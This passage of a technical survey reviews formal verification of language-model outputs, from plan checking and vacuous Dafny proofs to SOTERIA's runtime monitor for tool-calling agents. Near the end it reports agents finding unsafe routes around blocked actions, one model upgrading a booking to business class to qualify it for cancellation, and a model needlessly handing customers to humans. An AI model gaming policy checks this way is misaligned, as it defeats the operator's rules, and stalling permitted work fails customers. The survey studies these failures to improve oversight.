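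Precision is the share of accepted plans that were valid, and recall is the share of valid plans that were accepted. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The scores leave out cases that received no verdict, which happened mostly because the model's files contained syntax errors.

| | No verdict | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with NuSMV | 6.87% | 99.44% | 93.34% | 96.30% |
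| GPT-5 alone | 0 | 99.65% | 99.65% | 99.65% |
| GPT-4o with NuSMV | 34.61% | 59.19% | 45.54% | 51.48% |
| GPT-4o alone | 0 | 97.00% | 67.99% | 79.95% |

An F1 score below 100% means that the pipeline made mistakes. Its precision of 99.44% means that about one in 180 accepted plans was invalid, so the pipeline is unsound. Rejecting valid plans would not by itself have made it unsound.

The pipeline can accept invalid plans even if NuSMV never makes a mistake. Suppose GPT-5 translates the plan "load at A, drive from A to C, unload at C" but omits the rule that driving requires a road. In the resulting graph, the truck reaches C and the driver delivers the parcel, so NuSMV correctly reports that F delivered is true. This proof about the graph applies to the plan only if the graph is an accurate translation, and the only evidence for that here is GPT-5's track record.

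That record also depends on what share of the plans were valid. The published figures imply that GPT-5 with NuSMV accepted about 0.7% of the invalid plans on which it reached a verdict. With the same error rates but only 10% of the plans valid, between 6% and 7% of the accepted plans would have been invalid.

Both language models gave better verdicts without NuSMV. Ramani and colleagues still favour the formal route because a direct verdict has no formal guarantee, but the pipeline's verdict has none either unless somebody checks the translation. The pipeline's advantage is that it leaves a file that a person can inspect and correct. The test didn't need temporal logic, since it involved no rules about what must happen before the goal is reached. PlanBench's tasks come from PDDL domains, so VAL could have checked the plans directly.

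### Missions for a farm robot

*As You Wish* (Zuzuárregui and Carpin, 2026) translates each request twice to catch translation errors. One copy of Claude Sonnet 4 writes the robot's mission, and another writes an LTL formula from the same request. To keep them independent, the system lets them compare only the number of tasks in the mission. A tool then generates example runs that satisfy the formula, and GPT-5 judges whether they match the request. A converter turns the mission into a graph, and the model checker SPIN checks the graph against the formula. The system can retry up to ten times per mission.

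They tested 14 missions five times each, without a real robot. One mission, from a farmer, was to plant 40 plants in a row, one yard apart. Eleven missions succeeded every time, one succeeded four times and two succeeded only twice, for a total of 63 successes in 70 runs. The two missions that succeeded only twice had vague wording, such as "low" instead of a number. The system detected 16 conflicts between the request, the formula and the mission, and resolved ten of them.

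The formulas come from a part of LTL called co-safe LTL, in which a finite beginning of a run is enough to show that a formula is true. It excludes "always", because no finite beginning can prove that a rule holds forever. For a mission that ends, "until" can replace "always". The rule about the truck's doors becomes (¬driving ∨ shut) U finished, where ∨ means "or".

Somebody still has to state the rule, whichever operators are available. One farmer asked the robot to plant a 300-foot row in a field of about 285 by 275 feet. The mission that fits this description scored five out of five, although it would have taken the robot out of the field. Zuzuárregui and Carpin therefore want constraints that apply to every mission. An example would be "always stay inside the field", but SPIN could check this only if the graph recorded the robot's position.

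### Formulas as hints and as filters

*VerifyLLM* (Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov, 2025) translates a household task into LTL but uses a language model, rather than a model checker, to make the final judgement. For each action, the model's input includes the atoms from the formula and up to five actions on either side. The model decides whether to keep, move or remove the action, or to add a missing one before it.

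For making tea, the formula is F heat_water ∧ F add_tea ∧ F serve. It doesn't specify an order, so a plan that serves the tea before heating the water would satisfy it. The language model has to supply the missing knowledge. In the paper's example, it detects that the cup has no tea in it, which is a useful check that a model checker couldn't make without a rule about tea.

The LTL formula made little difference in the experiments. Grigorev and colleagues measured how closely the corrected plans matched reference plans, on a scale from 0 to 1. The full system scored 0.183, compared with 0.178 without LTL and 0.072 without the language model's corrections. All three scores are low, partly because a good plan can differ from the reference. Only the language model judges whether a plan passes, so a plan that passes can still break the formula.

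An automaton can instead act as a filter while the language model writes the plan. After each action, a program updates the automaton and rules out every next action that would lead to "broken". If the doors are open at B, the model can't write "drive to C" and must choose another action, such as shutting the doors. PlanGPT's validator similarly excludes actions whose preconditions are false. As long as the program correctly tracks which atoms are true, every plan written this way obeys the safety rules.

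Liveness rules are harder to enforce, because no single step breaks them. The program can prevent the plan from ending before the parcel is delivered, but if the truck has already left A without the parcel, the model can keep adding steps forever. To avoid this, the program would have to look ahead through the combined graph of states and rules before allowing each step, which amounts to doing the planner's search.

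## Faithfulness: whether the formal statement says what was meant

A customer writes, "Take the parcel to C and bring the truck back." A language model turns this into a planning task with the correct roads and starting positions, but writes the goal as only at(parcel, C). A planner returns the same four-step plan as before, and VAL accepts it, although it leaves the truck at C, where no road leads out. The planner and VAL both worked correctly, because the task they received did not require the truck to return.

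The mistake also hid the lack of a road back to A, which the customer needed to know about. With at(truck, A) in the goal, the task has no solution, as the unsolvability certificate for this example proved. A faithful translation would have produced no plan, and someone would have asked about the missing road.

No checker can prove that the goal is faithful to the customer's intention, because that intention isn't a formula the checker can compare with the goal. But researchers can measure how often translations go wrong and look for ways to catch the mistakes.

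### What the usual tests measure

Researchers test translations in four ways. The table shows how a translation of the truck request could pass each test and still be wrong.

| Test | What it asks | A wrong translation that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | Can a program read the file? | One that omits road(B, C) |
| Solvability | Does a planner find a plan? | One with the goal at(parcel, C) |
| Equivalence | Is the task the same as one that an expert wrote? | One with the same omission as the expert's version |
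| Intent | Does the task allow what the customer wanted and nothing else? | None |

Syntax and solvability are popular checks because a program can test them without knowing the request. An unsolvable file at least makes the failure visible, as when LLM+P left out the facts that connect the floor tiles. But a solvability check can also reject a faithful task and accept an unfaithful one, as it would for the truck request.

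Equivalence is harder to test because there are many ways to write the same task. *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) counts two tasks in the same domain as equivalent if renaming the objects can give them the same initial state and the same set of goal states. Its program represents each task as a graph, with a node for every object and every atom. It then adds to each goal every atom that must be true whenever the goal is reached, and tests whether the two graphs match.

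The added atoms matter even in the truck example. The goals "at(parcel, C)" and "at(parcel, C) and at(truck, C)" are equivalent here because the driver can unload the parcel at C only if the truck is there, and the truck can't leave. Comparing their text would wrongly mark one of them as an error.

Each domain needs its own method for working out which atoms to add, and Zuo and colleagues wrote methods for three. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026) still had this kind of check for only those three domains. For the others, it compared the structure of the files.

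### How often translations go wrong

The 2024 *Planetarium* results show how much pass rates can differ between tests. GPT-4o wrote PDDL problem files from task descriptions. Of these files, 96.1% were readable and 94.4% were solvable, but only 24.8% were equivalent to the reference. The best model, a version of Google's Gemma 2 27B that the researchers had trained on such tasks, reached 34.2% equivalence.

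Not all of these errors were misunderstandings of the request. The Blocksworld and Gripper domains in the test don't divide objects into types, but the models kept adding types, probably because other published versions of these domains have them. Scores rose considerably when the researchers ignored this mistake. Some descriptions were also abstract, such as "Invert each individual stack of blocks", which leaves the model to work out where every block should go.

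Newer models make far fewer errors, at least on clearly worded tasks. In *Integrating the Unified Planning Framework via MCP with Large Language Models*, Saraiva and Kirste had two open models build each task step by step. The model calls a tool to declare an object, an initial fact or a goal, and a planning library checks the declaration before adding it. For instance, the library rejects an atom that refers to an undeclared truck or has too many arguments. After each change, the model receives the whole current task, and it can undo one declaration without rewriting the rest.

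The test covered 2,550 tasks from Blocksworld, Logistics and Rovers. Qwen 3.5 got 6 of them wrong and GPT-OSS got 15 wrong, so both were more than 99% accurate overall and at least 98% accurate in every domain. When the same models wrote the whole PDDL file as text, Qwen 3.5 got 7.1% of the tasks wrong and GPT-OSS got 5.5% wrong.

The library rejected 1,612 of the 92,845 tool calls, and 43% of the rejected calls would have made the task wrong. It has no access to the right answer, so it catches only errors that break the domain's rules. For example, it would accept at(parcel, C) as a goal even when that goal is wrong.

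Even when they wrote the file as text, these models did far better than GPT-4o had on *Planetarium*. Part of the gain comes from better models, but the tasks were also easier. The descriptions came from templates that spell out the starting position and the goal, leaving little to interpret. Saraiva and Kirste say the method still needs testing on real users' language, with its ambiguities and omissions.

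Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, collected goals that video game testers had written informally and had six models translate them into PDDL. All six translated more than 92% correctly, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached 96%. The errors came partly from ambiguous wording and partly from limits on what the domain could express.

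A wrong translation can still lead to a valid plan, so counting valid plans makes translations look more accurate than they are. In Saraiva and Kirste's study, four of Qwen's six wrong translations led to valid plans because the planner happened to find a plan that also worked for the correct task.

Translation is harder when the model also has to write the domain. Laule and colleagues had PDDLCoder write both the domain and the problem. Most of its failures on the 106 tasks were plans that didn't work rather than missing plans, so solvability would have been a poor measure here too.

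PDDLCoder's most useful safeguard was a second language model that is given the English description and the plan, but not the PDDL. It can detect, for example, that the plan takes a ring off a peg while another ring is on top of it. Without this check, working plans fell from 95 to 73 and failing plans rose from 9 to 28. The second model can also miss errors. When Gemma 4 31B was used for every step, it often failed to point out faults, and 31 plans didn't work.

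### Repairs that change the request

Many systems send the planner's error messages back to the model and let it repair the file. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,000 tasks from 13 domains. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B wrote a readable file 76% of the time, and a planner could solve only 10% of the readable ones. Training on correct examples raised these figures to 86% and 80%. Adding up to five rounds of repair made little difference, with 85% readable and 81% of those solvable.

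Every task in that test had a solution, so an unsolvable file had to be wrong. A user with a new request doesn't know whether it has a solution. Suppose a model translates the truck request faithfully and the planner finds that the truck can't get back to A. If the model has to keep revising the file until the planner finds a plan, it can add a nonexistent road from C to A or drop the return from the goal. Either change makes the task solvable without helping the customer.

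In *LAPI(S)2*, Musumeci, Drid and colleagues instruct the model not to change the initial state during repairs, which guards against it inventing a road. The instruction should also cover the goal. In their test of 140 tasks, all the final plans passed the plan validator VAL, but only 73% ran in a simulator built from the correct domain.

### Proofs that prove very little

The same problem arises when language models write programs with proofs, because a specification can require almost nothing. In Dafny, a method's postcondition goes in an "ensures" clause, and the verifier accepts the method only if it can prove that clause. The following file has no such clause:

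```
predicate IsMax(nums: seq<int>, m: int) {
  m in nums && forall x :: x in nums ==> x <= m
}

method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (m: int) {
  m := 0;
}
```

The predicate correctly defines m as a maximum when m is in the list and nothing in the list is larger. The method ignores the list and returns 0. Dafny accepts the file because nothing connects the method to the predicate. Adding "ensures IsMax(nums, m)" to the method makes Dafny reject it. If the predicate is then weakened to "m >= 0", Dafny accepts the method again, although it still returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7.

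*VERIFIED BUT VACUOUS* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar example to separate three questions that a single "verified" score combines: whether the verifier accepted the program, whether the proof refers to a separately defined specification, and whether that specification captures what the user asked for.

To answer the first two questions, they had Claude Opus 4.7 use a method other researchers published in 2025, in which a language model writes Dafny code and a compiler turns it into Python. The model made ten attempts at each problem in three collections of short programming exercises. The last two rows of the table show percentages of the programs that Dafny accepted.

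| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs written | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Dafny accepts the program | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| It has a postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| The postcondition uses a separately defined predicate or function | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

The worked example in the method's prompt probably explains much of this. It has no postcondition, only test cases that Dafny assumes to be true during verification and checks when the program runs. For the 94.7% of accepted HumanEval programs without a postcondition, Dafny proved that the program was well formed and would finish, but not that it computed the right answer. Most of them did, but the evidence for this is that 92.6% of all the HumanEval programs passed the benchmark's basic tests, and the proof adds little to it.

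Vempaty and colleagues point out that their check looks only for a reference to a named definition, so the specifications outside the 1.9% aren't necessarily empty. A postcondition written directly in the method, such as "ensures r == 2 * x", can be meaningful and still fail the check, while a named predicate that is always true passes it. The 94.7% with no postcondition at all is the more informative figure.

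For the third question, they used their own system, VCG, which rejects any component without such a reference. On two sets of Rust programming exercises, VCG produced 1,080 and 1,545 fully verified programs. Of these, 124 (11.5%) and 229 (14.8%) failed hidden tests. The failures could come from inadequate specifications, errors in the translation from Dafny to Rust, or errors in the tests, and the study doesn't separate these causes.

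They also tested the specifications directly on the second set. A check called Post2Exe turns a postcondition into a small program and runs it on correct and incorrect outputs. Of the 1,316 programs that passed the hidden tests, only 535 (41%) had specifications that passed this check and a similar one for preconditions, so a correct program can evidently have a faulty specification.

A specification can also be empty because its assumptions are impossible. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which a language model had to translate into Lean the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The model declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became a theorem that Lean would accept. Tolmach and Klaus also cite an agent that translated graduate-level mathematics.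 Lean accepted 89.5% of its statements as well formed, but only 60.5% were faithful.

### Ways to catch a bad translation

The most direct safeguard is to have somebody who knows what the request means read the formal statement. This is slow, and people make mistakes. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025) had people review changes to the rules that determine who can use what in a cloud system. On the hardest task, accuracy rose from 39% to 93% when the reviewers had a readable summary of the requests that the rules allow. But such a summary can't show what is missing, and a reader who has forgotten about the truck will see nothing wrong with at(parcel, C).

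Another safeguard is to translate the request into a formula several times and compare the results. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (Hall and Eiers, 2026) did this for 64 safety requirements of a dialysis machine, using Claude Sonnet 4.6. For each pair of formulas, an SMT solver looks for a situation in which one is true and the other false. If there is none, the formulas are equivalent.

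Twelve of the 64 requirements produced formulas that disagreed. In the paper's example, the dialysis fluid must be between 33 °C and 40 °C, and the translations differ on whether exactly 33 °C and 40 °C are allowed. The solver returns those two temperatures, so an engineer knows what to ask. After a language model rewrote the twelve requirements more precisely, the translations of each one agreed.

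Agreement still doesn't prove that the translations are right. The model may choose the wrong reading when it rewrites a requirement, so the system shows the result to the user. Several translations by the same model can also share an error. If all of them omit the truck's return, the solver will report that they are equivalent.

Translating the formula back into ordinary language can reveal an omission, but only if somebody compares the result with the original request. Hall and Eiers had the model translate its 64 formulas into English and back, and all 64 results matched the starting formulas. The same round trip would miss the error in the truck example, because at(parcel, C) becomes "deliver the parcel to C" and then at(parcel, C) again, which still leaves the truck stranded. A customer who reads "deliver the parcel to C" is more likely to notice the omission.

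A solver can also detect suspicious formulas without any information about the intended meaning, for instance by testing whether a rule's condition can ever be true. Hall and Eiers found a dialysis requirement that applies when the pressure in a vein falls below a limit, and another that requires the pressure to stay at least 22.5 mmHg above that limit. If a machine always obeys the second requirement, the first never applies. An engineer has to decide whether that is intended or whether one of the requirements is too strong.

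Examples can test whether a formal statement says what was meant. A positive example is something the statement should allow, and a negative example is something it should rule out. Positive examples alone can miss a specification that is too loose. For instance, "m >= 0" accepts the correct maximum of every list of positive numbers. The negative example "0 for the list 5, 3, 7" reveals the mistake, because the specification accepts that too. For the truck request, the firm could show the customer a final state with both the parcel and the truck at C. If the goal allows that state and the customer objects to it, the goal is wrong. But examples catch only the mistakes they test for, and a person who forgot the truck when writing the goal may forget it again when choosing examples.

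### Settling for one direction

Some uses don't need a formula that matches the intention exactly. *Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) distinguishes two such uses. If a company enforces the formula, the formula should be sufficient, meaning that everything it allows is acceptable. If the company assumes the formula holds for somebody else's system, the formula should be necessary, meaning that the original statement implies it.

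Their example is "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated." A language model proposes several formulas, including these three, from the strictest to the weakest:

1. Every request needs a client certificate and a signed token for payments.
2. Every request needs a client certificate.
3. Every request needs some valid credential, such as a key, a token or a certificate.

An SMT solver works out which formulas imply which others. The search for a sufficient formula then starts with a strict one that a language model has judged sufficient, and tries to weaken it. Before each move to a weaker formula, the language model checks whether the extra cases it allows would still satisfy the original statement. For example, moving from formula 1 to formula 2 allows requests that have a certificate but no payment token. If the service must have proof of permission to make payments, those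 requests aren't acceptable, and the search stops at formula 1. A search in the opposite direction finds the strongest necessary formulas.

Acar and Goldweber proved, and checked in Lean, that the method returns only sufficient formulas if the language model never wrongly says yes. If the model wrongly says no, the result is only stricter than necessary. Poor candidates also can only make the result too strict, because the method adds an always-false formula to the list. If every other candidate for the truck's goal omits the return, a model that answers correctly rejects them all, and the user gets a goal that no plan can achieve instead of one that omits the return.

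The proof doesn't show that the language model answers correctly, so we still have to trust a judgement about meaning. The method breaks that judgement into smaller questions, and only one kind of wrong answer is dangerous. Experts judged the method's choices safe in all 20 cases from Amazon's cloud service, but 20 successes out of 20 are still compatible with a failure rate of almost 14%. Choosing by majority vote was unsafe in 25% of the cases. The same language model without the ordered steps was also unsafe in 25%, and it rejected every candidate in another 30%. Among 152 further statements, Acar and Goldweber confirmed three unsafe choices, and there may be more, because they inspected only the cases that a language model had flagged.

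### Checking a chatbot's answers against a policy

Amazon sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks, which tests written answers against a company's rules. An airline could use it to check what its chatbot tells passengers about refunds. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, explains how the service works.

Language models first translate the company's policy into a set of logical rules, M. This happens once, and the company's experts can then read, test and correct the rules. For each answer, three language models separately translate the text into premises P and a conclusion C. Unless all three translations agree, the service by default reports that the answer is ambiguous. Otherwise an SMT solver gives one of these verdicts:

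- **Valid:** M and P together imply C.
- **Invalid:** M and P together imply that C is false.
- **Satisfiable:** M and P leave open whether C is true.
- **Impossible:** P contradicts M.

In one example, a senior wants to visit a park in the low season with $35.40, and a chatbot answers that this isn't enough. The park charges $37.50, less 40% for seniors, plus a $10 processing fee and 10% tax, which comes to $35.75. Visitors can also buy credits for $0.60 that are worth $1 each. Using them lowers the discount to 25%, but with $15 of credits the visit costs $35.34, which the senior can afford. The solver found both the case where $35.40 is too little and the case where it is enough, and returned "satisfiable", so the answer didn't pass. Claude Opus 4.1 had judged the same answer valid.

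An and colleagues report more than 99% "soundness", but they use the word in a weaker sense that allows some wrong approvals. Their measure is

soundness = 1 − (wrong approvals / all decisions)

The service made 1,689 decisions in the main test and approved 179 answers, 10 of them wrongly. Its soundness is 1 − 10/1,689, or 99.4%, but 5.6% of the answers it approved were wrong. The table compares the service with other methods on the same test.

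| Method | Answers approved | Wrong approvals | Wrong share of approvals | Soundness as defined above | Share of correct answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's service, three translations | 179 | 10 | 5.6% | 99.4% | 14.9% |
| Amazon's service, one translation | 344 | 27 | 7.8% | 98.4% | 28.0% |
| Three language-model judges, all agreeing | 396 | 30 | 7.6% | 98.2% | 32.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking | 671 | 49 | 7.3% | 97.1% | 55.0% |
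| Approving nothing | 0 | 0 | – | 100% | 0 |

An and colleagues acknowledge that their measure rewards caution, and they also report the share of correct answers that were approved. They chose the measure because their customers run chatbots that handle thousands of requests and want to know how often a request ends in a wrong approval. A passenger who reads an approved answer instead needs to know what share of approved answers are wrong. On that measure, the service's lead over three language-model judges is small enough to be due to chance.

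As with GPT-5 and NuSMV, faulty translations can lead to wrong approvals even if the solver makes no mistake. In this test, nobody had corrected the rules the language models wrote. An and colleagues also tried the service on Ryanair's refund policy, before and after people spent several hours correcting the rules. Wrong approvals fell from 2 out of 13 to none out of 20, and the share of correct answers approved rose from 25% to 45.5%. The Ryanair test was small, though, and only about a third of its cases were new to the people who corrected the rules.

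Some of the errors arose because exceptions appeared in a different part of the document from the rules they modified. Ryanair's policy first rules out refunds for anyone who missed a flight that operated, then later allows them for passengers whom the airline didn't let on board. The language models translated both statements as absolute rules, so the service marked a correct answer about such a passenger as impossible. The policy itself was also unclear in one place. It offers refunds for delays of at least five hours but doesn't specify whether passengers who travelled anyway can claim, which only the airline can settle.

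The service can also return its findings to the chatbot, which then revises the answer and submits it again. With policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%. But revision gives wrong answers more chances to pass. The main test included 14 questions that the documents didn't answer. After up to ten rounds, the service had approved an answer to one of them, while three language-model judges had approved answers to nine.

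Formal rules can also improve answers without being used to check them. In *VERAFI*, Akinfaderin and Subramanian (2026) used Amazon's service to write accounting rules and put them in the prompt of a system that answers financial questions. The share of correct answers rose by 4.3 percentage points to 94.7%. No solver compares the finished answers with the rules, so there is no guarantee that the answers follow them.

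## From a verified plan to what happens when it is carried out

The driver following the verified four-step plan loads the parcel at A, sets off for B and runs out of fuel halfway. VAL correctly found the plan valid under the domain model, which has no atom for fuel and so only requires the truck to be at the start of a road before driving. The truck is now between A and B, a position the model cannot represent.

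Adding fuel to the model would help. PDDL can track quantities, so the drive action could require and consume ten litres. VAL would then reject the plan if the initial state listed an empty tank. But the initial state may wrongly list 40 litres because the gauge is stuck, and the improved model still leaves out punctures and snow. A modeller can add any one of these but cannot include everything that could matter.

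A plan can also fail because the agent doesn't follow it. A language-model agent chooses each action by generating text, so it can depart from the plan even when the plan is in its prompt.

### What a monitor can stop

A runtime monitor is a program that inspects each action just before it happens and can block it. For the truck, it can enforce rules, such as keeping the brakes on while the doors are open. It can also check whether the world matches the model. The truck should be at B after the first drive, and if its position sensor shows that it isn't, the monitor can suspend the plan and call somebody. The monitor can't refuel the truck, but it stops the plan from continuing on a false assumption.

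Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* identifies exactly which rules a program can enforce by watching a run. If the program can only halt the run, those rules are safety properties, which forbid something. The monitor has to decide at each step from only the run so far. It can refuse an action that would irreparably break a rule. If a rule requires something to happen later, such as the delivery of a parcel, there is no violation to refuse yet, and stopping the truck won't deliver the parcel. A monitor that blocked every action would enforce every rule about doors and speed but would also prevent every delivery.

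Some monitors can also delay actions or insert their own, which lets them enforce a few more rules. Suppose an agent must read each file back after writing it. The monitor can't delay the write until the agent requests the read, because there would be nothing new to read. It could insert the read itself, but supplying missing steps in general requires planning, because the monitor has to work out what those steps are.

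There are even some safety rules that a monitor can't enforce. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, distinguishes actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. For example, a monitor can stop the truck from leaving A, but it can't stop the clock from reaching noon. It can therefore report that the parcel missed a noon deadline, but it can't make the parcel arrive on time by blocking actions.

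A monitor also has to see every action. In OpenShell, an NVIDIA product for running agents in isolation, a supervisor outside the agent's environment checks the agent's network requests and can allow a read while blocking a write through the same service. The supervisor also keeps the real passwords and keys and adds them to a request only after checking it, so the agent has none to use elsewhere.

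Dantas and colleagues consider monitoring the most mature way to enforce rules on agents, but found that its guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences of steps. They describe one study of agents that handle customers' transactions. When 94% of unsafe actions were blocked, the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings, though no second study has confirmed these figures. The agents kept finding other unsafe routes. An agent learns from a refusal what it can't do now, but by then it may have taken steps that it can't undo.

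Checking the plan beforehand helps with both problems. Before the agent writes anything, a verifier can confirm that the plan includes a read after every write. If the plan leads to a dead end, the agent can replace it before acting on it. But the check applies only to the plan, and the agent may do something else. A system can combine the two methods, using the monitor to enforce prohibitions and the plan to get the required steps done.

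### Soteria: a plan for cancelling a flight

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) presents such a system for agents that call software tools, like an airline's booking functions. The airline's policy is an ordinary document, and the tools don't enforce it. If an agent calls the cancellation tool for a passenger who has already flown, the tool cancels the reservation anyway.

The preparation happens once for each domain. A language model reads the policy and the descriptions of the tools and drafts two kinds of specification, which people then check clause by clause. A **tool contract** covers a single call. For a payment tool, the precondition might be that the amount is positive and the payment method valid, and the postcondition that the tool returns a confirmation number. A **policy formula** covers the whole sequence of calls. One rule requires a check, before any cancellation,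 that the passenger hasn't flown any of the flights:

∀c ∈ Cancel ∃k ∈ NoFlown: k ≺ c ∧ k.reservation = c.reservation ∧ k.result = true

In words, for every cancellation c there is an earlier check k of the same reservation, and k confirmed that no flight had been flown. Other formulas follow data from one call to the next. A refund amount, for example, must derive from an earlier look-up of the reservation, so the agent can't invent it. (This formula requires only that the amount depends on the look-up. A refund of twice the fare would pass it too.)

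For each request, the language model writes a plan as a guarded transition system. This is a graph of states in which each arrow can carry a tool call and a guard, a condition that must be true before the agent may follow the arrow. Here is the paper's example of a faulty plan for cancelling a reservation:

| State | What happens | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Look up | Get the reservation | Check age |
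| Check age | Compute the hours since booking | Check rules |
| Check rules | – | Cancel if hours ≤ 24, otherwise Not permitted |
| Cancel | Cancel the reservation | Done |

The plan ends in either "Done" or "Not permitted". It reads well and applies the airline's 24-hour rule correctly, but it never checks whether the passenger has already flown.

Soteria turns the plan into proof obligations for Dafny, the programming language and verifier from the earlier example about maximums. At each state, it keeps a formula that describes everything the plan has established so far, built from the guards on the way there and the postconditions of the tools already called. Dafny then has to prove three things:

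1. **Every call meets its contract.** What the plan has established must imply the tool's precondition.
2. **The plan can't get stuck.** Some run must be able to reach each state, and at least one guard must be true there. If "Check rules" had guards for fewer than 24 hours and for more than 24, a booking exactly 24 hours old would have nowhere to go.
3. **Every complete path obeys the policy.** For this, the proof keeps a numbered log of calls, with their inputs and results, and tests the formulas on the log wherever the plan ends.

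The faulty plan fails the third test. The formula is true on the path to "Not permitted", which has no cancellation, but false on the path to "Done", where the log contains one cancellation and no flown-flight check. Dafny reports the failure, and the language model gets the name of the broken rule and tries again, up to eight times in the main experiments. To pass, the plan needs both the check and a guard that sends passengers to "Not permitted" if the check finds that they have flown.

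Standard procedures such as cancelling and refunding recur in many requests, so Soteria stores verified sub-plans for them. A larger plan calls a sub-plan as if it were a tool, and the proof uses only the sub-plan's contract. GPT-5.4-mini produced a fully verified plan in 65 of 68 planning attempts on the airline tasks with sub-plans, and in 38 of 60 without them.

The proof assumes that the tools behave as their contracts describe, and it covers only plans without loops. Any gap in the formulas is also a gap in the proof. For instance, the rule above sets no time limit, so an agent could check the reservation in the morning, wait until the passenger has flown, and cancel it in the evening.

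### Enforcing the policy while the agent works

If no plan passes every test within the allowed retries, Soteria uses the plan that passed the most tests and warns the agent about the rules that remain unproved. The agent sees even a fully verified plan only as a list of remaining steps and may choose other steps. The monitor therefore checks every call, whether or not the plan was fully verified.

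Before each call, the monitor adds the proposed call to the record of calls so far and tests the relevant formulas on the result. Suppose the agent looks up reservation RES123 and then tries to cancel it. The record contains no check for flights already flown, so the monitor blocks the call and returns the reason. The agent then checks and finds none, so the monitor allows the second attempt. The list of remaining steps helps the agent recover from a block by showing a way to finish the task.

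After each call, the monitor compares the result with the tool's postcondition, the same precaution as checking whether the truck has reached B. If the cancellation tool returns a reservation that is still active, Soteria stops the whole task because the proof relied on a contract that has turned out to be false.

A stricter mode allows only the calls that the plan lists next. It prevents an agent from departing from the plan, but it also blocks harmless calls. For example, if the customer asks about another reservation during a cancellation, the agent can't look it up.

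### What the experiments measured

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks with four language models. In some tasks, the agent talks to a simulated customer of an airline or a shop. The others come from Toolathlon, a collection of long jobs involving files and documents. The researchers compared Soteria with using no guardrail, with NeMo Guardrails, which has a language model judge each call, and with AgentSpec and Agent Behavioral Contracts, which monitor calls with formal rules.

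The first three columns of results show the percentage of tasks that an agent completed without breaking a rule, first with the best of the four alternatives and then with Soteria. The last column compares task completion with Soteria and without any guardrail, whether or not the agent broke a rule.

| Model | Airline (50 tasks) | Shop (114) | Toolathlon (43) | Toolathlon, completed in any way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
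| GPT-5.4-mini | 50 → 60 | 20.2 → 35.1 | 2.3 → 11.6 | 11.6 → 11.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36 → 62 | 38.6 → 45.6 | 2.3 → 16.3 | 14.0 → 16.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30 → 70 | 31.6 → 56.1 | 4.7 → 9.3 | 16.3 → 9.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56 → 88 | 46.5 → 90.4 | 11.6 → 18.6 | 30.2 → 18.6 |

With Soteria, agents broke none of the measured rules. With each alternative, agents broke some rules whichever model they used, and the best result was 93% of tasks without a violation.

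Much of the gain in the shop came from getting agents to act. Without guardrails, Claude Opus 4.6 often gathered everything it needed for an exchange and then transferred the customer to a human. It made the required change in only 57% of the tasks that called for one. A plan that states which tool to call next prevents these unnecessary transfers. Soteria also had ready-made procedures for each domain, which none of the alternatives had, so part of its advantage may come from those procedures.

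To separate the parts of the system, He and colleagues added them one at a time on the airline tasks:

| | GPT-5.4-mini: no violation | GPT-5.4-mini: success | Gemini 3 Flash: no violation | Gemini 3 Flash: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 74% | 44% | 54% | 32% |
| With verification | 80% | 46% | 56% | 32% |
| With sub-plans | 80% | 50% | 58% | 38% |
| With the monitor | 100% | 60% | 100% | 62% |

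Verifying the plan did little by itself. GPT-5.4-mini still broke rules in a fifth of its tasks, even though nearly all its plans can pass verification once it has sub-plans. Most of those violations probably happened because the agent departed from a correct plan. Adding the monitor prevented these violations, but the study didn't test the monitor without a plan, so it doesn't show how much the plan adds once the monitor is in place.

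The plan probably does matter when a rule requires a later step. Toolathlon's rules include reading each file back after writing it, which the monitor can't force. Gemini 3 Flash broke at least one rule in 21 of the 43 tasks without guardrails, mostly by writing files without checking them, and broke none with Soteria. Either the plan or the check for unfinished obligations at the end of each task led it to read the files back.

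The monitor enforces the same formulas that the researchers used to count violations, and a working monitor blocks every call that would break one of its prohibitions. The count of zero violations therefore mainly confirms that the monitor works, not that the agents obeyed the airline's policy as a person would read it. He and colleagues corrected some formulas and added missing ones while auditing the results, but at least one published formula is still looser than its rule. It accepts compensation of either $100 or $50 per passenger without tying the higher amount to cancelled flights and the lower one to delays.

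An agent can also satisfy a rule in an unwelcome way. In one airline task, GPT-5.4-mini without guardrails upgraded a reservation to business class to make it qualify for cancellation. He et al. call this a workaround that the policy doesn't permit, but none of their 24 airline formulas forbids it. The monitor would let an agent cancel the reservation if the agent had upgraded it, looked it up again and made the flown-flight check.

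On Toolathlon, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 13 of 43 tasks with no guardrail but only 8 with Soteria, and Claude Haiku 4.5 dropped from 7 to 4. Most of the tasks that Opus completed without a guardrail involved a violation, so whether the drop is a loss depends on how much the broken rules matter. Writing a file without first looking at the folder may be harmless, unlike deleting a customer's data.

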